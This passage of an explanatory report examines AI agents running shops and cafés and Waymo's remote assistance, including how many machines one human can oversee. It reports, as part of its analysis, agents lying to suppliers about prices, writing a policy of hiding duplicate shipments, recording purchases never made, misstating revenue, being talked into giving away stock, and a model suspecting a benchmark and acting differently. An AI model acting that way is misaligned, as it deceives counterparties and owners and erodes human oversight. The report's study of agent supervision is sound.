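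Claudius also got a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up an item's full price, while a discount gives up only part of it. The fall in discounts alone was therefore a misleading measure of the manager's success.

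By the end of this phase, the business had expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses had become rare. It still couldn't reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

Anthropic counted the enforced procedures among the most effective changes but couldn't be sure which change helped most, because it had upgraded the model and the tools over the same period and employees had begun to tire of haggling. It thought the manager, Seymour, might even have done harm. Seymour used the same model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses, including an eagerness to please. A procedure brings in a fact the agent didn't have, such as a supplier's real delivery time, while a manager of this kind mostly gives a second opinion on the same information. A third agent, which sold custom clothing and other branded goods, was more successful, partly because its job was clearly separate.

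The agents still made several errors. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee claimed without evidence that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. The employee then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had proposed it. Claudius, which seems to have confused naming the manager with choosing one, announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the project's staff had to take back control. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test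 the system. They talked the agent into giving away its whole stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Why errors build up

If a chatbot advises a shopkeeper to charge $2 for a can that cost $3, the shopkeeper may notice, and the next question starts afresh. An agent like Claudius can enter that price into the checkout itself, and the shop then loses a dollar on every sale until somebody changes it. The low price also sells more cans, which looks like a reason to order more. Claudius's discounts spread in a similar way, because customers used existing discounts to bargain down prices it had already quoted. In Franklin and Graesser's definition, an agent's actions, including its mistakes, affect what it senses later.

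An agent that runs a shop never hands over a finished piece of work, as a coding agent does with code or an office agent with a report. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a test for agents that run vending machines, contrasts a seller's decisions, which affect stock and cash long afterwards, with evaluations that end when a task or transaction is complete. Since there is no natural moment to accept or reject the work, the owner has to choose one.

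The choice matters because the cost of errors depends on how long each one lasts as well as how often they happen. Suppose an agent sets one bad price a week, and each loses $10 a week until the owner corrects it. If the owner checks every week, a bad price lasts half a week on average and costs $5. If the owner checks every 12 weeks, it lasts six weeks on average and costs $60. The agent sets 12 bad prices in 12 weeks either way, but they cost $60 in total with weekly checks and $720 with one check at the end.

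An agent that keeps working also gets evidence that could correct its errors, such as a falling balance or a complaint. Claudius received plenty of it, but in the first phase corrections often didn't change what it did, or the change didn't last. When a customer told it that nobody would pay $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink free, it kept the price. Showing it the cost of each item worked better than telling it once to stop selling at a loss, because it saw the figure every time it set a price.

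### Vending-Bench and what it leaves out

Andon Labs had tested agents on a simulated business before it put one in an office. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine to run. Each task was very simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long periods. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and tries to end a simulated year with as much money as possible. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs added these problems after seeing what happened to its real machines.

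Scores have improved a great deal. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much as the best model made.

An agent with a high balance may have acted in ways its owner wouldn't accept. Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier about what it had paid its previous distributor, understating the prices by about a fifth. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy should be to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers, and a note like this turns one dishonest decision into a habit. But dishonesty isn't necessary for a good score, since Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer, never lied.

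Some agents also recognise that they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November. The model remembered details of the benchmark's paper, treated a supplier's closure as a set-up and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It placed only small orders, so it did not get wholesale prices. Its score may therefore understate how well it would run a real shop, though a model that wrongly suspected real suppliers would have the same problem.

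Vending-Bench also simulates the customers. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week, so an agent that stocks sensible products at sensible prices will sell them. A real shop has to attract customers, and some may propose unusual deals, such as a contract for onions. The simulation is harder in another respect, because the agent has to work without human help, whereas the results from Anthropic's office partly reflect the help the agent received from people.

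### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, who greet customers and fill the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*), and the shop had not made one by August.

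Luna also had trouble enforcing its own rules. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged training for months but took no further action. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Two months earlier, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson had described the company's shops and cafés as having no human decision-makers.

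Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened the same month with an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, permits and job adverts, while baristas made the coffee. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month Mona had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken $5,700 in sales. Some of the money went on setup, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona forgets past orders once they leave its context window. Other purchases were bad ideas, and Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

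By November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). With so few customers, it would probably lose money even if every order were sensible. New shops and cafés run by people often lose money too, and neither experiment included a similar human-run business for comparison.

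The simplest business has done best. In June 2026, Petersson told Fortune that the vending machine in Anthropic's office had become "a bit boring" within six months, and that he doubted people could do much better. But *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked a similar agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything in a rush the night before the event, and the supplies only just arrived in time.

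### The owner's job

The people supervising these agents act much like a shop owner with a hired manager. They set limits, read the accounts and step in when something has gone wrong. Feng and colleagues' observer has only a log and an off-switch, whereas an owner can also change the rules from week to week.

Limits work best where mistakes can't be corrected in time. A bad price usually costs little each day, so an owner can wait to catch it in the weekly figures. A signed contract or a dismissal is much harder to undo. Anthropic kept humans in charge of payments for this kind of reason, and Andon Labs employs Luna's staff itself, on guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

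For everything else, the owner depends on information, and the bank balance isn't enough.

| What the owner needs to see | Errors it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Profit on each product after discounts, refunds, credits and gifts | Cubes sold below cost; refunds in place of discounts |
| Orders and promises that haven't yet reached the accounts | The onion contract; thousands of rubber gloves |
| Bank records and a count of the stock by a person | Payments to an invented account; supplies noted as bought before the agent had ordered them |
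| Changes to the agent's notes and rules | A policy of hiding duplicate shipments; a meeting that never happened |
| Staff records set beside the agent's own policies | An attendance rule that the agent had stopped applying |

These figures should come from the bank, the checkout and the suppliers where possible, because an agent's summary can look precise and still be wrong. In one message, Seymour Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and said $12,287.25 remained, but the difference is $12,350.80.

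An owner also needs to know how many hours people spend helping the agent. Anthropic wrote that its agents still needed a great deal of human support, to stock the shelves and to step in when the agents got into trouble with customers, but didn't say how many hours this took. If a vending machine makes a profit of $200 a week before the cost of this help, and the help costs $50 an hour, four hours a week would cancel the profit.

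## Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published the size of its fleet and its support staff, so its need for human help is easier to measure than that of Anthropic's shop. Its cars carry passengers day and night without a driver, and a small group of people helps thousands of them when they run into difficulty. Waymo also publishes a safety record that compares its cars with human drivers, and no office agent has a similar record.

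### How a car asks for help

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless vehicle companies how they use remote staff. Waymo replied in a letter that its cars send a request when they meet an ambiguous situation. A remote assistant responds with information or advice, such as a path around an obstacle, and the car decides whether to use it. The car does all the steering and braking. The exchange usually lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to a pool that takes requests from any car. A specialist team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing.

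Waymo's remote assistants wait for a car to send a request rather than watching for signs of trouble, so the car has to detect that it needs help. Experienced users of Claude Code, by contrast, interrupt about 9% of its runs.

Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers, and that they can reject bad advice. But a car can reject advice only if it has some sign that the advice is wrong, and the cars have not always done so. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

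### Forty-three cars for each assistant

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one assistant for every 43 vehicles. Roughly half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines. Waymo told Markey that its ratio of operators to vehicles was confidential. That ratio may differ from the one calculated here because it may count only the cars in service.

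That would be a better measure, because parked cars seldom need help. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week. If they averaged 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 were moving at any moment, or 23 for each assistant. The fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by late November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Waymo would need about 105 assistants on duty to keep February's ratio.

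Without knowing how often the cars request help, outsiders can't tell whether 43 cars per person leaves the assistants idle or overstretched. All seven companies refused to give Markey that figure. Waymo called it a trade secret and said that requests per mile had fallen over time. Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry's use of remote staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

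### How many machines one person can serve

Research on robots offers a way to calculate the limit. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with the time a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Call this T, and call the time a person needs to get the robot going again I. Each robot then takes up I minutes of the person's time in every T + I minutes, a share of I / (T + I). The person has no time left when the shares add up to one, so the largest number of robots is

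(T + I) / I = T/I + 1.

If a car drives alone for 60 minutes (T) before it needs help, and each request takes 1.5 minutes (I), one person can serve 60/1.5 + 1 = 41 cars. While the person helps one car, the other 40 are driving. An ordinary car can't be left alone, so T is close to zero and each driver can manage only one. The result is close to Waymo's 43 by coincidence, since Waymo hasn't published T or a precise figure for I.

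Olsen and Goodrich warn that the two times are hard to determine. I includes the time needed to understand the situation, which grows as a person switches between more robots. T depends partly on trust, because people who don't trust a robot step in sooner. A designer could also raise T by making the robot slower, which wouldn't get more work done. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested two common versions of the formula and found that both overestimate how many robots people can handle. They also distinguish between how long a robot can work alone and how long its operator thinks it can.

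Even if the times are accurate, 41 cars is the most the assistant could handle, and a safe number would be lower. Handling 41 would leave the assistant no spare time and require each car to ask for help just as the assistant finished with the last one. The table shows what happens when requests arrive at random, as the code changes did in the earlier queueing example. The average times are still 60 and 1.5 minutes.

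| Cars for one assistant | Share of time the assistant is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48% | 1.2 minutes |
| 30 | 70% | 2.7 minutes |
| 41 | 90% | 7.0 minutes |

A shared pool like Waymo's makes these waits much shorter because any free assistant with the right training can take the next request. This works as long as the cars run into trouble independently, so it fails when one event affects hundreds of them.

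### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but sometimes a car sent a request to an assistant to confirm that it could go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and hadn't yet adapted them to its much larger fleet.

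Waymo (2026) confirmed in a filing to California's utilities regulator that delayed assistance was part of the problem. The cars had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for assistance rose far above normal and assistants took longer to reply. Cars waited for the confirmation they had requested, some at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a Waymo manager later told city supervisors the company hadn't suspended service sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

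Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Some reports mistook the number of stops for the number of stalled cars. The total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so it doesn't show how many were due to slow answers.

The delays also affected emergency services. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), a summary of a hearing by San Francisco's transportation authority, states that at least three Waymo cars got in their way, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overwhelmed, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

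The formula helps explain how a system that normally copes can fail so quickly. Suppose the power cut reduced the time between a car's requests from 60 minutes to 10, and each request still took 1.5 minutes to handle. The limit would fall from 41 cars per assistant to fewer than eight, so 70 assistants could serve at most 537 cars. If all 829 were driving at once, each would wait more than six minutes for every answer, even if no car in any other city needed help.

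In *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied this problem for centres that assist driverless cars. They found that the size of a batch of requests affects performance more than the average arrival rate. A company that staffs for an average day may therefore be badly short of people in an emergency.

City supervisors questioned Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines, but distance can't explain the waits. A signal takes about 0.25 seconds to travel between a car and an assistant abroad, compared with 0.15 seconds for an assistant in the United States. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and that the problem was an "operational management failure".

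Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars ask fewer questions. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an alert. Reducing confirmations resembles Anthropic's move away from approval prompts in Claude Code and carries a similar risk, because nobody will correct a car that wrongly decides to go. Waymo also said it had improved staffing for major incidents but didn't give numbers.

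Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, describes a different safeguard in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). If a truck gets no reply, it carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Such manoeuvres are harder in a crowded city. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, observed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants who treat each car as a separate case may struggle to clear a jam like that, because they may have to move the cars in a particular order.

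California has since tightened its rules. From July 2026, a state law required companies to let emergency services reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The state's new regulations also set standards for remote staff and require cars to leave an area closed for an emergency, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

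### Fewer crashes, but a freeway ban

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. In February the company had reported a 90% reduction over 127 million miles, but that figure covered only crashes with serious injuries or deaths, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a decline in safety.

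The record comes from Waymo itself. It covers the cars and the assistants together, so it doesn't show how much the assistants contribute. It also leaves out harm that doesn't involve a crash, such as the delayed ambulance.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called them "an imminent hazard to public safety", Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The company then stopped freeway driving in all five areas that had the service, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). It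 was the second such pause of the year.

Days later, Waymo filed two safety recalls with the federal regulator, as Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. One was about closed freeway lanes, and the other was about cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The recalls covered the whole fleet, and one still had no fix at the end of November, according to Rivers. Waymo's cars were still running on city streets.

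The ban is consistent with the crash figures. Closed lanes and police signals make up a tiny part of the 270 million miles, so a car could handle them badly and still have an excellent average. A road crew in a closed lane could be at risk despite that average, so a regulator has good reason to act before someone is hurt.

Remote assistance is also weakest in cases like these, because a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one has no reason to request help. Similarly, a customer service agent doesn't escalate a wrong answer that it is confident in. More assistants would have helped during the power cut, when cars were waiting for answers, but they can't help a car that doesn't send a request.

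### From cars to office agents

The formula also applies to office agents, but it gives much smaller numbers. Suppose an agent takes 70 minutes to write a report that needs 35 minutes of a person's time, as in the earlier office example. That person can keep 70/35 + 1 = 3 agents busy. Doubling the time each agent works alone would raise the limit to five, but only if the longer reports took no more time to check. Waymo can have dozens of cars per assistant largely because most requests from the cars take seconds to answer.

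Office agents can also all need help at once. If a company has 200 agents that use the same supplier's website, a change to the login page could stop all of them within minutes. The company could prepare as Waymo now does, by setting an alert for sudden rises in requests for help and having agents stop asking questions they can safely answer themselves. It could also decide in advance which work to pause.

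Waiting for a person's answer usually does less harm in an office than on the road. A car that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance, while an agent that stops halfway through a market summary normally delays only the summary. An employer can therefore let agents stop and ask more readily than Waymo can, and doesn't need someone on duty to answer within seconds.

Noticing errors is much harder in an office. A car can often detect that it is stuck, because it isn't moving or can't find a clear path. A report with a wrong figure in the third paragraph looks as finished as a correct one. In Olsen and Goodrich's terms, the agent's performance has fallen below an acceptable level, but nothing signals that its time alone should end. Someone has to read the report to find the error, and correct reports take just as long to read. Crashes also leave damage and police records that researchers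 can count, but an employer that doesn't check its agents' reports may never learn how many were wrong.
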